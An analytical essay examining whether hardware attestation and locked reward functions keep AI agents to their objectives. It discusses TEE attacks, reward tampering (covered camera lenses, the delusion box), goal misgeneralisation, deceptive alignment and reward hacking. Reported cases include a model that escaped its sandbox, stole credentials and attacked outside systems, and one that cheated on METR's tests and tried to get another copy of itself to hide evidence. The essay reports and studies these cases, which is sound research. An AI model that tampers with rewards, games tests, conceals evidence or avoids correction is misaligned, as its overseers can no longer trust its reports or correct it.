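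All these schemes shift trust to whoever secures the building. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's machines. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain from attacking its own servers. The location check also doesn't protect against software attacks. If an administrator at an endorsed data centre extracted the root secret from a server with a Milan processor, the server would still pass the check.

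### Which adversaries can use these attacks

| Adversary | WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM | Milan extraction | FATCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder on the network | No | Only after taking over the host and its firmware | No |
| Administrator working remotely | Only with help from someone on site | Yes | Only with help from someone on site |
| Data-centre technician | Yes, with administrator access as well | Yes, with administrator access | Yes, but tested only on small robotics computers |
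| Operator with the machine on its own premises | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same reservation |
| AI system running on the machine | Only by getting a person to fit the device | In principle, after taking over the host and its firmware | Only by getting a person to apply the pulse |

An operator who keeps the machine on its own premises is better placed than anyone else to attack it, and this is the party that a commitment to a rival has to restrain. Suppose two delivery firms promise each other not to bid below a certain price, and each runs an attested bidding agent in its own depot. Each firm controls the operating system, can open the case at night, and can practise on identical servers first. A firm that wants to cheat needs to extract only one key. It can then send the rival false reports that pass every check, and the rival can't enter the depot to look for evidence of the theft.

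If the machine is in the rival's building instead, the rival could use the same attacks to read the firm's secrets or alter its agent. A certificate from the operator would give no assurance, because the operator would be vouching for its own honesty. The firms need a third party they both trust to guard the hardware. For two ordinary companies, a large data centre may be enough.

Two states, or two companies competing to build the most powerful AI, would find it much harder to agree on such a host. The gain from cheating might far outweigh the damage to a data centre's reputation, and a government can compel a company on its territory to open a server. Flashbots points out that users must also trust that nobody in the supply chain kept a copy of the hardware keys, and a state may have influence over the factory. An enclosure that destroys its keys when opened would help most between rivals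 like these, if both sides could inspect its design and examine a random sample of the finished devices.

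## A locked reward function and an agent that can alter its inputs

An operator or a rival state may profit from changing an AI system's goal, but the system usually would not. If the system plans towards a goal, replacing that goal would normally make it worse at achieving it, so a lock that stops the system from changing its own goal may prevent something it would never try. However, the system can have a strong reason to alter the information that determines its score, and locking the goal doesn't prevent that.

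### Why an agent might protect its own goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect their goals unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency. An agent has to judge a proposed new goal by the goal it has now. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent facing a change that would make it want to burn books. Its future self would destroy what it currently values, so it has strong reason to refuse the change.

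Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which arise because the goal is physically stored. A goal can refer to its own storage, such as "maximise the time for which my stored utility function reads zero", and the agent then succeeds by rewriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show it to its opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro considered self-referring goals and memory shortages unlikely in practice. Miller and colleagues extend the third exception to promises, bargaining and blackmail, which work only if others can see at least part of the agent's utility function.

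Omohundro also expected systems to rewrite vague goals as explicit utility functions, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it could keep buying tickets forever. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the underlying theorem shows only that such an agent can be exploited, and doesn't directly imply that the agent will be driven to become consistent. The argument for goal protection is therefore strongest for planners that already use an explicit utility function, and weaker for agents built on language models, which rarely contain one.

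### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use next. Whether the agent keeps its original function depends on how its designers define the value of a plan.

One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose the program expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it keeps its goal, but only 5 if it replaces the goal, because it would then stop trying to win.

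| Agent | How it values a plan | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its current function, allowing for how the change will affect its play | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping and replacing its goal, so it might replace it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every later version of it will act equally well by the original utility function, even if it can change itself in any way at any time. Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but only for agents that change themselves when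 they expect a strict improvement. The later proof also covers ties, but it assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do.

If the argument is right, a hardware lock is most useful for badly designed agents. It would stop the hedonistic program's command from working and protect the ignorant program from a careless change. A realistic agent would not change its goal even without a lock, apart from Omohundro's exceptions, so the lock mainly protects that goal from developers, intruders and bit flips.

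The lock can also do harm. A realistic agent with a badly written goal will resist correction, and a lock with no update key also prevents the designers from changing the goal. Locking the goal is also a mistake when it is supposed to change as the agent learns. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with such a goal would want to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges every later goal by its current one. Its designers would do better to lock the learning procedure and leave the goal free to change.

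Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop an agent that had a reason to get around them. The agent might build a second machine to do the calculations it can't do itself, or run a new layer of software on top of the protected one, and read-only memory wouldn't prevent it from doing either.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their 2016 proof also doesn't rule out a much simpler method. The chess program could keep its utility function and alter the chess software to report wins.

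### What read-only memory leaves exposed

The reward an agent receives depends on the function that calculates it, the inputs to that function, and the channel that delivers the result. Reward tampering means raising the reward by altering any of these. Reward hacking is a broader term for getting a high reward in any way the designers did not intend, including ways that alter none of the three.

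Suppose a cleaning robot has its reward function in read-only memory.

| Part | In the robot | How the robot could tamper with it | Does read-only memory prevent this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Code that returns 1 if the image shows no dirt, and 0 otherwise | Rewrite the code to return 1 every time | Yes |
| Inputs | The camera image | Cover the lens | No |
| Channel | The memory and wiring that carry the score to the planning program | Overwrite the stored score with 1 | No |

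The robot's task lasts ten steps, and it earns 1 for each step in which the camera image shows no dirt. Cleaning the floor takes six steps, with some dirt in view throughout, so the robot earns 4 in the remaining four steps. Covering the lens takes one step, so the robot earns 9. A robot that plans for the highest total will cover the lens. The reward function still matches its hash, and it correctly outputs 1 because the image contains no dirt.

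A camera that signs its images wouldn't help, because it would also sign an image taken with the lens cap on. The designer could make the function give no reward for dark images, but the robot could then tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent that similarly adds fake diamonds to its own view.

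They also consider a reward function that takes the full history of the agent's actions as input, so it could withhold reward once the robot had covered its lens. In theory, such a function can always prevent this kind of tampering if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. But a function that rewards only one exact sequence of actions is as hard to write as the robot's program, and a less strict one may still reward a robot that blocks its camera by parking under a tablecloth.

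The channel that carries the score is exposed even if the reward function's code is read-only, because the score changes at every step and has to be stored somewhere writable. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game. A capable agent might use such a bug to set its score directly. Designers can defend the channel by putting the score on a separate chip that the agent can read but not write. This doesn't protect the reward function's physical inputs, such as the state of a floor.

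### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalizes the covered lens to a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses and applies a program that the agent chooses. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of highly capable agent would use it.

A reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to maximise reward, programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If *P* is the probability that it does and *r* is the average reward without using it, the agent will use the box by the time

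*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

For an average reward of 0.4, this is 62.5 per cent. The formula is cautious because it assumes that ordinary work could earn the full reward of 1 if there is no box.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations alters its inputs to produce the observations that count as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions makes its inputs so simple that it never predicts wrongly. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constantly altering its inputs, because it learns nothing about the world from data it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, and give full proofs only where they could find them.

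They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best strategy for the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box became the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. For example, once the cleaning robot has covered the lens, it keeps earning reward only while nobody removes the cover or reprograms it, so it has a reason to keep its owner out of the room. Storing its code in read-only memory would prevent reprogramming, but the owner could still take off the cover.

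### Could an agent learn what the reward stands for?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even a very clever robot could never be sure that its reward stands for a clean floor. Every reward it has received could mean either that the owner values clean floors or that the owner values sending the reward. No observation can refute the second explanation, because anything that satisfies the owner reaches the robot as a reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

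The argument works only if the robot has reason to test its suspicion. Suppose it spends one step covering the lens and another waiting to see whether a reward arrives. If no reward comes, it can still clean the floor and earn 2. With a 30 per cent chance that covering works, the expected total is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1, slightly more than the 4 from cleaning at once. If fresh dirt arrives every day for 30 days, the robot needs to test only once but gains five extra points each day if the trick works, so testing is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only about 1.3 per cent. This part of the argument looks sound for an agent that plans far ahead and loses little by experimenting. It would be weaker if a failed test led to a large loss, for instance because the owner scraps any robot caught with a covered lens.

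According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, the argument also assumes that the agent has a wide enough range of actions, and that an advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible at all. Hardware can make the first assumption false for a simple machine. A robot with no arms can't reach a camera behind a ceiling grille, but an agent with internet access could pay somebody to cover it. Whether people could still win against such an agent depends on what they control, and the argument puts little weight on their ability to act first.

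A more basic objection, raised in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained models may not pursue reward at all. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and a robot that never covered its lens in training was never rewarded for doing so. It may have learned to clean, or to do something else that happened to score well. Still, the testing organisation METR reported in 2025 that leading models had raised their scores on some programming tasks by changing the tests or the scoring code.

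Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, along with their concerns about each. One is myopia, building an agent that optimizes only for the near future. This wouldn't help with the cleaning robot, because covering the lens becomes worthwhile from the second step and cleaning only from the seventh. A robot that plans far enough ahead to clean would therefore also have reason to cover the lens.

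### Judging outcomes with the current objective

The main reply is to change how the agent plans. A standard agent tries to maximise the total reward it will actually receive, which is the sum of R(*s*(*t*); θ(*t*)) over future steps *t*, where *s*(*t*) is the state of the world and θ(*t*) is the setting of the reward function at that step. Everitt and colleagues examine agents that score every predicted outcome with the reward function they have now. Such an agent, deciding at step *k*, replaces θ(*t*) with θ(*k*) throughout the sum, so changing the function later can't directly raise the total.

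The change could still matter indirectly, by altering what the agent does later. In a small grid world, an agent collects rocks and diamonds, and its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also alter the function on its own. The standard agent changes the function so that rocks and diamonds both score 1, and collects both. A second agent plans using its current function and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third also uses its current function but plans as though that function will govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It gets the correction and collects diamonds, as the designers intended. If the initial function were locked in hardware, the correction would fail and all three agents would collect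 rocks.

This method protects the reward function but not the camera. To address tampering with the inputs, Everitt and colleagues draw on Hibbard's proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. A planning agent holds these beliefs as a summary of its past observations, which it uses to predict what comes next. If the cleaning robot's summary records that the floor under the covered lens is still dirty, covering the lens returns 0 and cleaning still returns 4.

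For this to work, the robot's model of the world has to keep track of dirt it can't see. If the model is trained only to predict camera images, tracking hidden dirt improves its predictions only when the dirt might come into view again, for example if the cover falls off. If a clean image always meant a clean floor during training, the model might predict that covering the lens cleans the room, and covering it would then return 9, as before.

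*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. That is a fair answer for errors that soon hurt the agent, but a robot that wrongly believes the floor is clean gets a high score and has little reason to check again.

The reward function must also be able to interpret the model's beliefs, which are stored as lists of numbers. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90 per cent confidence in a first possibility as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the first possibility is "clean" and the reward function is in read-only memory, the function would start rewarding dirt once the robot had learned the new model. The designers could lock the model too, but the robot couldn't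 then learn about new rooms. Or they could translate each new model's beliefs into the old format, but the translator would need as much protection as the function.

A further assumption is that the reward function and the model affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can inspect the objective, because an agent might then change it to look more cooperative. Attestation is meant to show others what a machine holds, so a lock may be useful even for an agent that plans in this way.

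Everitt and colleagues say their methods still leave designers with the problem of writing a good reward function. They would rather remove the agent's motive to tamper than isolate or encrypt the reward, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defences. But removing the motive requires control over how the agent plans, which designers can't simply write into the weights of a trained network.

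### When the hardware computes the objective wrongly

A reward function is a mathematical rule that a machine has to calculate, and the calculation can go wrong even when the code in read-only memory is intact. For example, a single flipped bit could turn a plan's correct score of 4 into 1,028.

Such errors are rare, but a planner that looks for the highest score will favour plans whose scores they inflate. Suppose one calculation in a billion returns a hugely inflated score. A planner that compares ten plans will almost never encounter one, but a planner that compares a billion has about a 63 per cent chance of encountering at least one. If it does, it will choose a plan with an inflated score over every correctly scored plan.

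The error may also depend on the plan. Rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. If scoring a certain plan produced that access pattern, the plan might get a false score every time. An agent that foresaw this would have reason to add checks, because a plan chosen by mistake will probably serve its goal badly. But a simple planner that has already scored the plan at 1,028 will carry it out without checking.

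Designers can add the checks themselves. Since the robot can never earn more than 10, the chip could reject any higher score, though this would miss an error that turned 4 into 6. Two different chips could also calculate every score and reject the plan if their results differed. If each makes an independent error once in a billion calculations, both will fail on the same plan about once in 10^18, and even then their wrong answers would usually differ. Deliberate interference, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could affect both chips at once, so they would need to be far apart or shielded. Neither check would detect a covered lens, because both chips would calculate the same score of 9, which is within the limit.

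## Why a trained model can depart from the objective fixed for it

Suppose the delivery firm has locked a correct reward function in read-only memory, the function receives accurate inputs, two chips agree on every score, and the agent can't interfere with any of this. Training can still produce an agent that overspends, because it adjusts the agent's weights until the agent scores well on the training examples, rather than copying the reward function into the agent. An agent can score well on those examples without learning the intended rule.

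### Different rules can earn the same reward

Suppose that in the firm's training examples, each courier sends only one bill per delivery. The reward function gives points for a payment that keeps the delivery's total within 200 dollars and deducts points for one that goes over. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, could then be either of these:

| Bills for one delivery | Policy A: total at most 200 dollars | Policy B: each bill at most 200 dollars |
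|---|---|---|
| 150 | Pay | Pay |
| 190 | Pay | Pay |
| 230 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 150, then another 150 | Pay the first, refuse the second | Pay both |

Only the first three cases occur in training. The policies behave identically in them and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the agent from B to A. The reward function would correctly penalise the second payment in the last row, but that case doesn't occur in training, and the function usually isn't running after deployment.

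Many policies can fit the same training examples. If an agent has to pay or refuse in each of 1,000 possible situations and training covers 900 of them, 2^100 policies (about 10^30) fit every training example. Most of these are haphazard, and networks tend to learn regular patterns instead. But the easiest pattern to learn may not be the one the designers intended.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways a trained system can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the designers write an objective that doesn't capture what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that looks right in training but is wrong in new situations, even if the designers specified the objective perfectly. Both can happen in the same system. A hardware lock would preserve a misspecified objective and would not prevent misgeneralisation.

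### The CoinRun experiment

The classic demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and became good at reaching the coin.

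The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "move right", which earned full reward as long as the coin was on the right. Locking the reward function would have made no difference, because nobody had altered it and it correctly gave no points for a missed coin.

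A simple score can make this kind of failure look like partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a coin often lies in the path of an agent that isn't looking for it. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

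Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall itself. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. A second component of the agent, called the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. One reward function had therefore produced two different substitutes for the intended goal in the same agent.

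Other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

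#### Repairing the training

More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

Later work showed that 2 per cent is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute led to different behaviour. Standard training taught the intended goal in one maze game once that share reached about 1 per cent, but two other games needed about 10 per cent.

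They also proved that training may not remove a wrong goal if it conflicts with the intended one in only a small share of training levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops when the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average. If the goals conflict in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal and scores zero there loses only 0.01 on average, so training can stop without correcting it. If the goals conflict in 90 per cent of the situations it meets after deployment, the same agent could lose 0.9.

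One remedy uses regret, the difference between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A second program searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. An agent that ignores the goal has a regret near 1 on some levels, so the search can find the failure even when the agent's average score is high. With ideal training, this method provably prevents goal misgeneralisation. In the experiments it usually beat standard training, but it failed when conflicting levels were extremely rare. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible score poorly.

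The delivery firm could use the same approach by adding split bills to the training. Somebody, or some program, would first have to think of split bills, whereas Langosco and colleagues knew which substitute to look for because they had built the game around it. The method also assumes that the reward function scores the rare cases correctly.

#### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train modern models in several stages, each with its own objective. A firm might lock the reward function for the last stage and assume that it determines the result. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption with 108 small agents that looked for coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, with 3 million steps for each stage. Brown and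 Young then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, even though they had never had to make such choices in training. A single score for how much an agent favoured each object correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of pairs that hadn't been used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second objective didn't include. When the two objectives shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

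These agents were small networks in toy mazes, and language models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a hash of the final reward function is an incomplete record of what shaped an agent. A chain of signed training statements, like those Chantasantitam and colleagues designed, could at least identify the earlier stages. Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history might eventually help people interpret such a record, but they have tested it only on small maze agents like these.

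### Does a trained network contain a goal?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the theoretical argument for a mismatch two years before the CoinRun results. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. The training program is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that earn a high reward. Their argument then runs as follows:

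1. For some tasks, a network that plans ahead will score better than one that follows simple habits.
2. Training selects high-scoring networks, so it may produce one that plans. The network is then an optimiser too, even if no programmer intended it.
3. A planner needs some standard for comparing plans. The programmers don't write this standard, and training favours any that gives good results on the training examples.
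4. Once training is over, the network's actions depend on its own standard and no longer on the reward function.

If the network's standard differs from the reward function, the network may work skilfully towards the wrong result in unfamiliar situations. The paper compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, and people often decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the network's standard to the reward function inner alignment, and matching the reward function to the designers' intentions outer alignment. Fixing a reward function in hardware does neither, though it can stop someone from changing one that matches those intentions well.

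The paper also describes a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, in which a network might model the reward function well enough to satisfy it during training as a means to some other end. An attested record of the training would accurately show excellent performance.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a trained network need not contain a goal at all. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without having that as a goal, and they say that image classifiers don't generally perform any search of their own. Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which its behaviour doesn't reveal. In 2019 they called the conditions that produce optimisers very poorly understood. The CoinRun agent may have had only a habit of going right, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisers.

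One proposed test for whether an agent is goal-directed uses only its behaviour. It compares how well the agent's path fits the pursuit of some destination with how well it fits a simple mechanical rule. On artificial paths in a small grid, the test gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to an agent that headed for the goal's old location, and 6.7 per cent to one that mostly wandered at random after its starting position had changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

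Whether a trained network has a goal or only habits affects how dangerous a departure might be. An agent acting from habit will make mistakes in some situations, while one that plans towards a wrong goal may look for ways around obstacles, including the people who want to correct it. But a locked reward function is no more reliable if the network has only habits. Such a network doesn't contain the locked goal either, and its behaviour in a new situation is whatever its weights happen to produce.

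### Reward hacking

A misgeneralising agent scores badly by the original reward function once conditions change, whereas a reward-hacking agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Anthropic gives the example of an AI playing a boat-racing game that awarded points at checkpoints. The AI found that it could earn more by circling them endlessly than by finishing the race. Unlike reward tampering, this requires no interference with the scoring, so locking the scoring would not have prevented it.

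#### When cheating spreads

A 2025 Anthropic paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, linked reward hacking to broader misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues studied this link in a larger experiment. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. This was meant to approximate a normal training run in which the developer hadn't worked hard to prevent or detect hacks.

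The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training and then behaved much worse elsewhere. In simulated tests of hacking skills, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answer key. One simulation contained notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading something malicious to an outside company but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the company seemed real and then attacked it. The model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

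Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. Trained models don't necessarily pursue reward, but this result suggests that some training can produce one that does. However, the researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

The model also appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Ordinary alignment tests therefore gave little sign of a problem, and a TEE would still have signed the good scores.

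All the attacks took place in simulations, and the researchers left out safeguards that Anthropic says it normally uses. Their conclusion that reward hacking in training may have caused recent real incidents is tentative. But the comparison with the earlier version of the model makes the training a plausible cause of the simulated attacks.

They recommend that developers search training environments for exploits and monitor what models do in training. For hacks that these measures miss, they suggest inoculation prompting. The developer instructs the model to misbehave during training, then removes the instruction, hoping the model has learned to misbehave only when told to. This may only hide the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common interventions, a model can behave well until something in its input triggers the old behaviour.

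#### One model with three results

An evaluation by METR (2026) shows that a score can differ from the achievement it is supposed to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

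| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in each row. A scoring program that checks only whether the final answer passes would count the cheating as success, and sealing that program in hardware would guarantee the least meaningful of the three estimates. The first estimate requires somebody to recognise that an attempt broke the rules. METR doesn't treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats.

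METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI could review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

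### Objectives written as text

Developers of language models often state their aims in prose. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic trains its models on a list of principles it calls a constitution. A developer could easily store a hash of either document in fuses. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models followed such documents.

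The researchers split three documents into 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from rules Google had written for an earlier chatbot. A language model wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement. They gave these prompts to 16 models from six companies and had other models judge the answers. In the main comparison, however, each company's model judged its own answers to prompts based on that company's document.

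| Company | Share of its model's answers that complied, by the model's own judgement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 75.9% |
| Google | 64% |

The researchers chose prompts that would draw out a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI's model broke its specification in a quarter of ordinary conversations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. Not every failure is serious. Under one OpenAI rule, a refusal should usually be a single sentence, and models from other companies often broke this rule by giving long explanations.

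Some of the low scores came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's specification required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down for being too specific, although CPR might save a life. Fixing this text in hardware would have preserved the conflict, so the model and anyone checking its answers would still have to choose between the two demands.

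Ahmed and colleagues also mention an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users more, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals in training. The specification didn't cause the change, so checking the specification's hash would not have revealed the problem.

### Frozen weights and new inputs

The delivery firm could respond by testing a model thoroughly and then freezing its weights, which would rule out a surprise like the GPT-4o update. But freezing the weights fixes only how the model turns inputs into outputs, and the inputs keep changing.

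A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let *a* be 1 if a charge exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the courier's message says "your manager approved this". The network computes

*s* = 2*a* − 3*b*

and refuses the charge if *s* is above zero. For an excessive charge with no such message, *s* is 2 and the network refuses. When the message appears, *s* is −1 and the network pays. Neither weight has changed. If no excessive charge in training came with that message, the −3 never cost the network any reward, so training had no reason to correct it. A real model has billions of weights and far more varied inputs, and nobody can list all the combinations that its training missed.

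An agent also adds to its own input as it works, so over a long task the original instruction may become a tiny part of the text it reads. *Technical Report* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original instruction over time. It measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens by giving agents competing goals, or by having them first pursue another goal as a step towards the main one. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required adapting over a long period and when something in the environment pushed them away from their goal.

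Newer models seem to resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models kept to that goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the records of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

This could easily happen at the delivery firm. Suppose a cheap model handles routine bookings and passes difficult ones to a better model, along with the conversation so far. If the cheap model has started treating the limit as optional, the better one may do the same, even though its weights and system prompt match their hashes. The firm could reduce the risk by starting each delivery with an empty conversation and passing on only a short, fixed form, but the agent would then lose information it might need.

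Freezing the weights also helps an attacker, because a phrase that gets one excessive charge approved will keep working until the firm changes the model.

### Training can bring behaviour closer to the written aim

Changes to training can sometimes correct these failures. A small change to the training levels corrected the failure in CoinRun, and developers have public tests for many common faults in language models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines whether AI systems can find such corrections themselves. The systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They had to improve the results on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

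The AI systems' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a test the systems hadn't used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method, and their methods did worse. Starting the AI systems off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. The researchers had only one attempt, so we can't infer much from the comparison about how well they could have done if they had been able to test and revise their methods.

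This is good evidence that training can reduce a fault already identified and measurable, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody has described. The word "well-characterized" in the title reflects this limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers might therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone. The usual tests would have missed the problem in Hacker-Opus.

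A firm that has locked its weights can't benefit from better training, however, unless its design allows updates.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that careful training has made the delivery agent very reliable, and it departs from its objective in only one task out of 10,000. If *p* is the chance of a departure in one task and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *n* tasks is

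1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each task has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tasks is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. A firm making 100 deliveries a day would reach 10,000 in just over three months. This probability doesn't depend on how secure the hardware is, and the attestation report for a failed task would be as valid as any other.

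| Chance of departure per task | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Better training can make a large difference. Cutting the rate of departures from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 100,000 would reduce the risk of at least one departure over 10,000 tasks from 63 to 9.5 per cent. Proving the improvement is harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a firm would need about 30,000 test tasks with no departures. To show that it is no higher than one in a million, the firm would need about three million. The test tasks would also all have to resemble the real work.

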